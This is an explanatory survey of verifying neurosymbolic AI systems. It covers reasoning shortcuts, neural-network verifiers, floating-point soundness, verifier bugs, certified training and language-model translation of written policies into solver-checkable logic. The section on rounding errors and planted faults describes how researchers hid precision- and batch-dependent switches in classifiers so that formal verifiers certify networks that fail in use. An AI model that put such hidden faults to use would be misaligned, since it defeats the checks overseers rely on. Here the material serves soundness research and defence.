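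Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong. In the worst case a designer has to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million. Processing each object separately avoids the need to label every combination, because what the network learns about a pedestrian in one scene then applies in all of them. In a photograph, however, another program first has to find the pedestrian, and it can make mistakes. Large pretrained models can supply concept labels with little effort, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that they misidentify even some basic visual concepts.

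Designers can also add rules. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights are never on together. If the network already recognises green lights, it can no longer report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. But it can still report a red light as a pedestrian, because that breaks no rule and the car stops either way.

The problem is worse for systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts. Such a system can swap two concepts and learn rules that compensate for the swap. Labelling the concepts then corrects them but doesn't ensure that the learned rules are right.

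### Making the ambiguity visible

If a designer can't remove the ambiguity, the system can at least report it. A method called bears, published by Marconato and colleagues in 2024, trains five to ten concept extractors on the same task and rewards them for finding different solutions. All of them learn to predict the labels, but their outputs differ for concepts the labels leave undetermined. Averaging these outputs gives high confidence for well-determined concepts and low confidence for the rest.

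Suppose half the extractors correctly detect a pedestrian and the other half detect a red light instead. Under the ordinary rule, all of their outputs lead to "stop". Under the emergency rule, the probability of "go" is only 0.5, so an ambulance set to drive on only at 95% confidence would stop. A single extractor with the shortcut would have led to "go" with near certainty.

Training several networks takes more computation and does not remove the shortcuts. But disagreement between the networks shows which concepts are worth labelling, and Marconato and colleagues report that asking people about the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of labels needed. The diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues serve the same purpose with one network. Neither method treats the concepts as independent, because doing so would hide this kind of uncertainty.

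### What a guarantee about symbols still covers

Constraint layers, checkers and proofs work with the concepts the network reports, α(g), rather than the true concepts, g. If one of them guarantees a formula ψ, it guarantees that ψ(α(g)) is true. The guarantee holds for the actual road only if ψ(α(g)) and ψ(g) always have the same truth value.

Training on labels can ensure that the formula that determines the label has the same truth value for the reported concepts as for the real scene. In the driving example, that formula is "there is a pedestrian or a red light", so a guarantee that the car stops in such cases still protects pedestrians. But the two truth values can differ for "there is a pedestrian" alone. If a designer gave the ambulance a constraint layer that enforces "if there is a pedestrian, brake", every output would satisfy the formula, and the ambulance would still drive at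 people whom the network reports as red lights. A neural network verifier could also prove that the system never reports "pedestrian" and "accelerate" together. The proof would be correct, but it would apply to scenes where the network reports a pedestrian, which may not be the scenes that contain one.

The usual reply is that this ambiguity is specific to certain tasks and that concept labels or richer rules can remove it. This can be proved for some tasks. An exhaustive search can show that the rules and training examples allow only one meaning for each concept, provided the search also covers solutions in which concepts share a meaning. For repeated inputs such as digits, the theorem of Wang and colleagues then limits the concept error after training on enough data. Nobody has yet shown that the conditions hold for real driving images, and in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues,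 even concept labels did not eliminate every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

A designer without such a proof can measure the problem by labelling concepts in test pictures. If the network reports a pedestrian in each of 300 randomly chosen pictures that contain one, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians, as long as the pictures it processes in use come from the same source. The sample has to include pedestrians at green lights and on roads without lights, because a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights may report both at a red light.

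## Proving properties of the network and the logic together

A neural network verifier can check every input in a region, such as all pictures that differ from a given one by at most a small amount at each pixel, rather than only a sample of test pictures. To verify a neurosymbolic system, it has to track all of these inputs through the network and then through the logic.

### A network with two neurons

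Most of the networks in this field use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pixel's brightness changes by x, where x lies between −1 and 1 in some unit, and a tiny network has two such neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)

The network's output is m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, the amount by which the score for "brake" exceeds the score for "accelerate". The car brakes as long as m is positive. Only one of the neurons h₁ and h₂ can be above 0 at a time, so m never falls below 0.5 and the network is safe.

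An exact verifier can prove this with a satisfiability solver, which searches for a counterexample. Here, that would be an x with m ≤ 0. Each neuron is either on or off, and in each combination the network is a linear formula. If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then x is positive and m = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The reverse case is symmetrical, and when x = 0 both neurons output 0 and m is 1.5. No case contains a counterexample, which proves the property. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Solvers discard many of them early, but the general problem is NP-complete.

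Integer programming handles the same cases by adding a variable for each neuron. For h₁, the designer adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions: h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a. Together, these make h₁ equal x when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. An optimiser then finds that the smallest possible m is 0.5.

Interval bound propagation is much faster because it tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit is negative, so the method can't certify this safe network. It allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which no value of x can produce.

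Changing the output to 0.9 − h₁ − h₂ makes the network unsafe, because m falls to −0.1 when x is 1. Interval bounds give a lower limit of −1.1. The bounds contain every value the network can produce, so their lower limit is never above the true minimum. The check therefore never passes an unsafe network, although it may reject a safe one.

Verifiers commonly tighten the bounds in two ways. The first keeps them as formulas in x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x, which leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 and m ≥ 0.5 for the original network. The second, called branch and bound, splits the region and bounds each part separately. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so even plain intervals give m ≥ 0.5, and the other half works the same way. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two methods on graphics processors and won the field's annual competition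 in 2026.

### Attaching the rules to the network

Manginas and colleagues extended interval bounds to systems that compute the probability that their rules hold. They first compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit. For the two driving rules, the circuit computes

P = brake + (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front) × accelerate

where each name stands for the network's score. The circuit contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which verifiers already handle. It can therefore be attached to the outputs of the object detector and the action selector, and the whole system saved as one file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks. The verifier then processes the rules like a few additional layers.

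Suppose that small changes to a picture can move "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9, "brake" between 0.6 and 0.8, and "accelerate" between 0.2 and 0.4. The interval bounds on P are:

- lower: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.606
- upper: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.86

The lower bound is above 0.5, so the picture counts as robust. These bounds are slightly too wide, because they combine a braking score of 0.6 with an accelerating score of 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. Requiring them to do so narrows the range to 0.612–0.83.

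The error is larger when a score appears several times in a circuit. If r and g are the scores for two lamps, the probability that exactly one lamp is on is r(1 − g) + g(1 − r). When both scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval bounds on this probability are 0.32 and 0.72, while the true range is 0.48 to 0.52.

Exact bounds take a lot of computation. If all the scores but one stay fixed, P changes linearly with the remaining score, so its lowest value is at one end of that score's range. The overall minimum therefore occurs where every score is at one of its limits. With n scores there are 2ⁿ such combinations, or about 2.2 trillion for the 41 labels in the ROAD-R driving data, and each needs its own weighted model count.

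Manginas and colleagues conclude that the task is NP<sup>#P</sup>-hard when it starts from the uncompiled rules. NP<sup>#P</sup> describes a search problem (NP) in which checking each candidate requires solving a counting problem (#P). Compiling the rules once removes the counting problem for later pictures but leaves the search. They show how much computation the obvious procedure takes, but a full proof of hardness would also have to show that no faster procedure avoids the search.

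### What the experiments certified

The first experiment tested how much precision the faster method loses in the logic. A network that read single handwritten digits with 98% accuracy passed its outputs to a circuit that added the digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.001. Manginas and colleagues compared interval bounds for the whole system with a hybrid that used interval bounds for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. The table shows the percentage of cases each method certified.

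| Digits added | Interval bounds throughout | Exact bounds for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| 3 | 86.11 | 86.17 |
| 4 | 81.21 | 81.33 |
| 5 | 76.67 | 78.31 |

With five digits, approximating the logic lowers the share of cases proved robust by less than two percentage points. The true share could be higher than 78.31%, because both methods approximate the network. It is unlikely to be much above 90%, since a network that classifies each digit with 98% accuracy gets all five right only about 90% of the time.

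The speed difference was far larger. When pixels could change by 0.01, the hybrid did not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours, even though its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method ran on one. The exact verifier Marabou could not load the combined system because it did not support some of the system's operations. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit reader alone.

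For the driving experiment, Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R videos. In each frame, the car was either moving on a clear road or standing still because of a red light or a car in front. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of the frames and ran the verifier on the rest, which took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

A digital camera usually stores brightness in 256 levels. If the network receives these as numbers from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The table compares the permitted changes with that step.

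| Largest change to any pixel | As a share of one brightness step | Pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/392 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1/78 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 1/39 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0.00% |

Even the largest change is only a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values, so the only 8-bit picture inside each region is the original, which an engineer could check by running the system once. Resizing a photograph can average several pixels into one and produce values between the steps, which makes the certificates slightly more informative. They still cover almost none of the changes that shadows, rain or a dirty lens would cause.

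The 0% in the last row means that the interval bounds had become too wide to prove anything, not that such small changes make the system break its rules. These networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the bounds narrow.

The certified property is also weak. It requires the rules to hold with a probability above 0.5, but a car acts on rounded scores. Those can break a rule that holds with a probability of 0.70. A verifier could check the rounded decision directly. The car breaks the braking rule if "accelerate" scores higher than "brake" while "red light" or "car in front" is above 0.5. Verifiers can handle conditions of this form, and this one requires no weighted model counting. In the example with ranges, "brake" never falls below 0.6, which proves that the car always brakes. Neither property would show that the detector's "red light" corresponds to a real one.

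### From metres to input vectors

Another approach starts from a property of the whole program and works back to the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, divide such a proof into three parts:

1. The program is safe with any component that meets a specification written in ordinary units, such as metres.
2. A network meets that specification if it has a certain property stated in terms of its own inputs and outputs.
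3. The trained network has that property.

Proof assistants are good at the first part and neural network verifiers at the third, but neither suits the second. Daggitt and colleagues call this missing link the embedding gap, after the function that turns quantities in the world into the numbers a network receives. Their tool, Vehicle, lets users write the specification once, then translates it into a training loss, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for the proof assistant Agda.

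Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The specification is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

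|c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. If the car's last two positions were p₀ and p₁, its next position is 2p₁ − p₀ + c plus the change in the wind. Replacing the positions with sensor readings adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the road extends 3 metres to each side. The Agda proof repeats this calculation for any number of time steps.

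The program converts each reading in metres, from the range −4 to 4, into a number between 0 and 1 before passing it to the network. The converted readings, x′ and y′, run from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the verifier has to show that c + 16x′ − 8y′ stays between 2.75 and 5.25. An engineer can compare 3.25 metres with a plan of the road, but would hardly notice a mistake in 0.90625. Vehicle derives these numbers automatically, and Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that its translations into loss functions and verifier queries are correct. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

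Daggitt and colleagues believe they were the first to combine a proof assistant with an automatic verifier in a modular proof of a complete neurosymbolic program, though they call the example a toy. Vehicle can verify only linear conditions, because Marabou has that limit. Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as exact, and Agda has to accept the reported result without checking a proof of it.

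The approach also needs a specification that someone can write down. The crosswind controller has two inputs with a physical meaning, so the proof covers every reading the car can receive while it is on the road. Nobody can write a formula over 230,400 pixel values that is true exactly when a picture shows a red light. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle does not apply easily to vision or language. Proofs for camera-based systems usually establish only robustness around particular pictures.

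### Rounding errors and planted faults

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. They show that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

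The method used by Szász and colleagues relies on sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. This gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 at either precision. A neuron that computes such a sum can therefore act as a switch that responds to how the network is run. The researchers built these switches into a digit classifier. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another classified 98.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

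They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Every configuration detected the switch that depended on batch size. None detected the precision switch when it was set to a precision the verifier did not use, and none detected the hardest switch based on the order of addition. That last switch is a weaker demonstration than the precision switch because it never activated in the eight environments they tried, while the precision switch did.

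These networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. Its certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between the top score and any other can shrink as the input changes. The certifier approves an input if the gap is larger than this constant multiplied by the permitted change. It calculates in exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of its code, but that proof assumes the network's own arithmetic is also exact.

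On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. For changes of the size people normally use, an extensive search found none for any test image. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. A similar change to a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

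Rounding seems to be a minor risk at normal perturbation sizes for a team that trained its own network. The risk is more serious for a network from an untrusted supplier, because a proof in exact arithmetic can't rule out a fault that depends on rounding.

Murray's solution adds an allowance to the required gap for the worst rounding error anywhere in the region. The new certifier rejected every false certificate in the study and took a few milliseconds per input. On five of six test models, the allowance eliminated few certificates. On CIFAR-10, the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, but rose to 27.52% once Murray measured the network's actual rounding errors in higher precision. The method covers fully connected networks with standard rounding, and Murray leaves reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

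Rounding is one of several differences between the network in the proof and the network in use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls these differences the implementation gap. Verifiers check a copy of the network in the ONNX format, which developers often make with unverified conversion software. The format does not specify the order of additions. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose a different algorithm for the same operation depending on the workload.

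Verifying the finished program code would avoid the problem, but general-purpose tools for this can't yet handle networks of realistic size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives an example of the difficulties. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does, so a verifier can't safely bound it by its values at the two ends of a range. Networks that use integers avoid some of these difficulties, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits the format.

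### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they contain bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set based on vision transformers, a type of image network. These results were unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of the problems, so comparing the tools' answers could not reveal the mistake.

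In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this with problems whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby, which hid 206 counterexamples from the usual quick searches. Any tool that certifies one of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, three leading verifiers.

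The organisers of the annual competition have also tightened their rules. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that earlier contests accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the original limits exactly. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

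Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result in the main part of the competition that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no recorded errors and came second. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

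A clean record is only moderate evidence of soundness. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so a tool loses points for a false certificate only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Verifiers would provide stronger evidence if they output proofs that a separate, much simpler program could check, since users would then have to trust only that program. Marabou can already do this for some types of network, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Checking the proof would prevent bugs in the search from producing a false certificate, but the proof would still describe the network in exact arithmetic unless it accounted for rounding.

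### Training networks to be provable

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. It calculates the worst output the bounds allow and trains the network to make even that output acceptable, rather than relying only on the worst input an attack can find.

In the two-neuron example, interval bounds gave a lower limit of −0.5 for the safe network. Reducing the weight on both neurons from 1 to 0.7 changes the output to 1.5 − 0.7h₁ − 0.7h₂ and raises the lower limit to 0.1, so the network passes the simplest test. It also reacts less strongly to its input, which is why certified training tends to reduce accuracy. Training with differentiable logics, as Flinkow and colleagues did, can also raise the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, but it does not control the bounds directly.

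Ladner and colleagues report results for recent image classifiers with certified training. The table shows the network with the most certified images in each setting. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| Images | Permitted change, in brightness steps | Classified correctly | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
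| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A change of two brightness steps is 78 times as large as the 0.0001 at which Manginas and colleagues certified 82.64% of driving pictures. Certificates for changes this large cover other pictures that a camera could take. But the driving pictures have 75 times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier that is wrong about one image in six is too inaccurate to rely on in a car. Manginas and colleagues expected certified training to let their method handle substantially larger perturbations, and left both that and tighter bounds to future work.

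Verifiers can now also load much larger networks. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but only 18 problems for it. A new version of the standard language for writing properties lets a property refer to several networks at once and include nonlinear conditions. That should make it easier to state rules connecting an object detector with a separate action selector. Murray notes that, outside the competition, certification based on Lipschitz constants has reached models with billions of parameters, though this again assumes exact arithmetic.

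The input regions covered by proofs have grown much less than the networks. One set of competition problems involves slight movements or rotations of a robot's camera indoors, which are closer to real use than independent changes to each pixel, but its examples allow only a hundredth of a millimetre of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Proofs over a whole operating range exist mainly for controllers with a handful of physical inputs. The competition includes such problems for control systems with two to six state variables and for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs.

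Some researchers try to cover more realistic changes by placing a second network, called a generator, in front of the first. The generator turns a few numbers into a picture, such as a handwritten digit slanted by a varying amount or a road scene with a car at a varying distance. The verifier then works with those numbers instead of every pixel. Such a proof can cover large visible changes, but it applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. If the camera misses a red light in dense fog, but the generator was trained on light mist and never produces such fog, the proof does not cover that failure.

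## Translating written rules into logic

Most rules that people want AI systems to obey are written only in ordinary language, in laws, contracts, medical guidelines and company handbooks. A solver cannot use them until someone translates them into formulas. Specialists used to do this by hand, but language models now do much of it, in a process researchers call autoformalization or rule translation. Every later proof starts from the translated formulas, so a translation mistake carries over into all of them.

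### From a sentence to a verdict

A typical system first uses a language model to turn a written policy into a set of formulas, M, and a list of the variables they use. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables. The facts become premises, P, and the chatbot's claim becomes a conclusion, C. The system then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and true-or-false statements can all be true at once. The solver looks for values of the variables that satisfy M and P but violate C. If there are none, C follows from M and P, and the answer is valid.

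An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate this in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* with the admission rules of a park. The low-season price is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can also pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

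Without credits, the chatbot's answer is correct, because the price is (0.6 × 37.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With 15 credits, the price before tax is 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found a case like this and did not confirm the answer. Two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had classified the answer as correct.

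The result here was "satisfiable", meaning the policy and the premises allow the claim to be either true or false. If they rule the claim out, the result is "invalid". If the premises contradict the policy, the result is "impossible". The system tests for "impossible" first because in logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the solver would otherwise confirm any answer.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

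Suppose an airline's policy contains the sentence "Passengers get a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, unless they took it." A good translation is

refund ↔ (delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled)

Even this translation involves a choice, since the sentence uses "if" and the formula uses "if and only if". Suppose one language model reverses the inequality and another leaves out the exception.

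| Passenger | Good translation | Reversed inequality | Missing exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours late, stayed at home | no refund | refund (wrong) | no refund |
| Six hours late, stayed at home | refund | no refund (wrong) | refund |
| Two hours late, took the flight | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| Six hours late, took the flight | no refund | no refund | refund (wrong) |

If a chatbot promises a refund to the passenger in the last row, a solver using the third translation will confirm the answer. Its proof is valid because the refund follows from the formula.

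Testing helps only if someone picks the right cases. A delay of exactly five hours gives the same result with either inequality, and tests with passengers who stayed at home don't reveal the missing exception.

An and colleagues found a similar problem with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists the exceptions much later in the document. The language model translated the general rule without the exceptions, but it also produced a separate rule granting refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. When a test question involved such a passenger, the two rules conflicted, and the system returned "impossible" along with both rules, which exposed the mistake. If the model had missed the second rule as well, the solver would have proved that the passenger was not entitled to a refund.

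### What Amazon promises

An and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks, a system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) made generally available in August 2025. In a short announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS offered "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow business rules, and up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In a longer post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS called the 99% "verification accuracy" and added the phrase "provable assurance". AWS did not explain in either text how it measured the figure.

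A customer creates a policy by uploading a document. The software splits it into passages, and a language model extracts variables and rules from each one, correcting any formulas that the solver cannot read. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which is a lot for a person to check.

Customers can inspect the rules as formulas or as "if … then" sentences. Fixed templates generate these sentences, so no language model can introduce a new mistake at this point. The software also warns about unused variables and contradictory rules. To test the system, customers can write questions with expected results or mark solver-generated scenarios as possible or impossible. The scenarios test only the rules, while the written questions also test how well the system translates ordinary language.

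AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* makes a narrower claim than the company's announcements. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. If no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, the system may approve a student's claim that a fake note excuses late homework. The checks also only report findings, so the customer's own software has to block bad answers.

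Other products use the same translation step without checking the output. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes an Amazon system for "verified" financial answers that translates accounting rules into logic, then puts the formulas and their English versions into a language model's prompt. The rules raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. But no solver tests the answers, and the paper calls the rules soft constraints.

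### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues tested Automated Reasoning checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. The answers were correct in 377 pairs. The researchers had created most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". They ran every example three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, and used the automatically translated policies without human corrections.

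The system approved 179 answers, of which 169 were right and 10 were wrong. In the other 1,510 decisions, it either classed the answer as wrong or could not determine whether it was right. The answer was right in 962 of those decisions.

The figure closest to the advertised 99% is what An and colleagues call soundness. Unlike soundness in logic, this is a rate, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. The table compares this measure with others, and compares the system with language models that judged the answers directly.

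| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were wrong | Wrong approvals among all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Three language models must agree, no solver | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| One language model, no solver | 35.4% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 2.1% |

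So about 94% of the approved answers were right, not 99%, and the system detected only 15% of the correct responses. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score better on their measure by withholding approval, and they also report the other measures. They defend the measure by arguing that companies want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval.

That number depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a checker processes 10,000 answers and approves 1% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones.

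| Wrong answers from the chatbot | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Approvals that are wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,485 | 0.07% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 750 | 6.3% | 99.5% |
| 9,000 | 90 | 150 | 37.5% | 99.1% |

The checker is the same in every row, and its soundness is always at least 99%, but the risk that an approved answer is wrong ranges from less than one in a thousand to more than one in three. A checker that approved everything would also have 99% soundness if the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time.

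The system is still useful. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the measured rates imply that only about 1.3% of the answers the system approves would be wrong. This estimate is rough, partly because the ten wrong approvals came from repeated runs and may involve as few as four different examples. An and colleagues also caution that altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

### When translations agree

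Most of the improvement over language models came from requiring multiple translations to agree. With only one translation, about 8% of the solver-based system's approvals were wrong, roughly the same share as when a single language model made the judgment.

Three language models translate each answer separately. The solver then tests whether each translation implies the same claim, so two formulas can agree even if they look different. By default, all three must agree before the system can approve an answer.

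The three translations mostly shared the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent. With one translation, the system approved 4.8% of wrong answers. If errors were independent, all three translations would approve a wrong answer only 0.048³, or about 0.01%, of the time. The measured rate was 1.8%, more than 150 times as high. One reason is that all three translations used the same policy, so a rule that was wrong in the policy stayed wrong however well the models translated the answer. The models may also misread the same ambiguous phrases.

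A person can correct the errors in the policy. After several hours of corrections to the Ryanair policy, wrong approvals in 62 tests fell from two to zero, and the share of right answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Only 18 of the tests had wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%, and only about a third of the tests were kept back during the corrections.

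Writing the rules down has an advantage over asking a language model for its opinion, because a reviewer can find a faulty rule and correct it once for every later answer. Translation can also reveal problems in the original document. Ryanair's policy, for example, offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim one. The airline has to settle that question before anyone can translate the rule correctly.

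The solver's counterexamples can also help a chatbot improve its answers. When An and colleagues returned them to a language model, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses. But repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. On the earlier test documents, the system approved an answer to one of 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable, after up to ten rounds. The language-model judges and other methods in the comparison approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

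### Errors that a solver cannot detect

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that run without errors and give the expected verdict but have the wrong meaning. The refund rule with the reversed inequality is an example. The correct and reversed versions are both satisfiable, so a solver that checks only satisfiability gives the same result for both.

To identify such cases, the researchers compared each translation with a reference formula they assumed was correct. A solver searched for an assignment that satisfied either formula but not the other. If it found none, the two were equivalent. Of 950 translations by language models, 260 gave the same verdict as the reference but were not equivalent to it.

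In practice there is no reference formula to compare a translation against, so the researchers trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to judge each translation using only the original text and the translated formula. They measured each method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

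| Method | 950 translations | Separate set of 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's verdict | 0.500 | – |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.863 | – |
| Translating back into English | – | 0.578 |
| Trained language model | 0.961 | 0.950 |

The solver scores 0.500 by definition, because the test pairs translations with the same verdict. The trained model's large lead over agreement is more informative. About a third of the test texts had also appeared in the model's training data, but it still scored 0.955 without them. It did worse with some unfamiliar styles of logic, scoring 0.642 on one dataset. A reference formula is one reading of a sentence, and other readers may disagree with it. On a set of disputed cases, the model scored 0.907 at predicting equivalence to the reference but only 0.679 at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the text.

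A learned judge cannot restore the guarantee either, because it also makes mistakes, as Kong and colleagues point out in their defence of symbolic checkers. They treat the translator as part of the network that proposes answers, while a sound program such as Lean still certifies every accepted proof. This ensures that the formula is proved correctly, but Lean never receives the original sentence, so it will accept a correct proof even if the rule was badly translated.

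Round-trip verification tries to check a translation without a reference translation. In April 2026, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett proposed a method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* that translates a sentence into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the system identifies which step went wrong and tries to repair it. The researchers tested the method on the Texas Transportation Code and Parks and Wildlife Code.

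They describe agreement as evidence of a faithful translation, but the refund rule shows that it isn't proof. If the first translation drops the exception, the English version will say that passengers get a refund for delays of at least five hours. Correctly translating that sentence back into logic gives the same faulty formula, so the two formulas agree. The method detects mistakes that change from one step to the next, but not information lost at the start. This may be why translating back into English did little better than guessing in the tests by Singh and colleagues. Someone reading the English version next to the original would probably notice the missing exception.

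Specific examples can also reveal information lost in translation. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a language model generates examples and a solver checks the general formula against them. An example in which a passenger takes a late flight and gets no refund would expose the missing exception, but only if the model accounted for the exception when it generated the examples.

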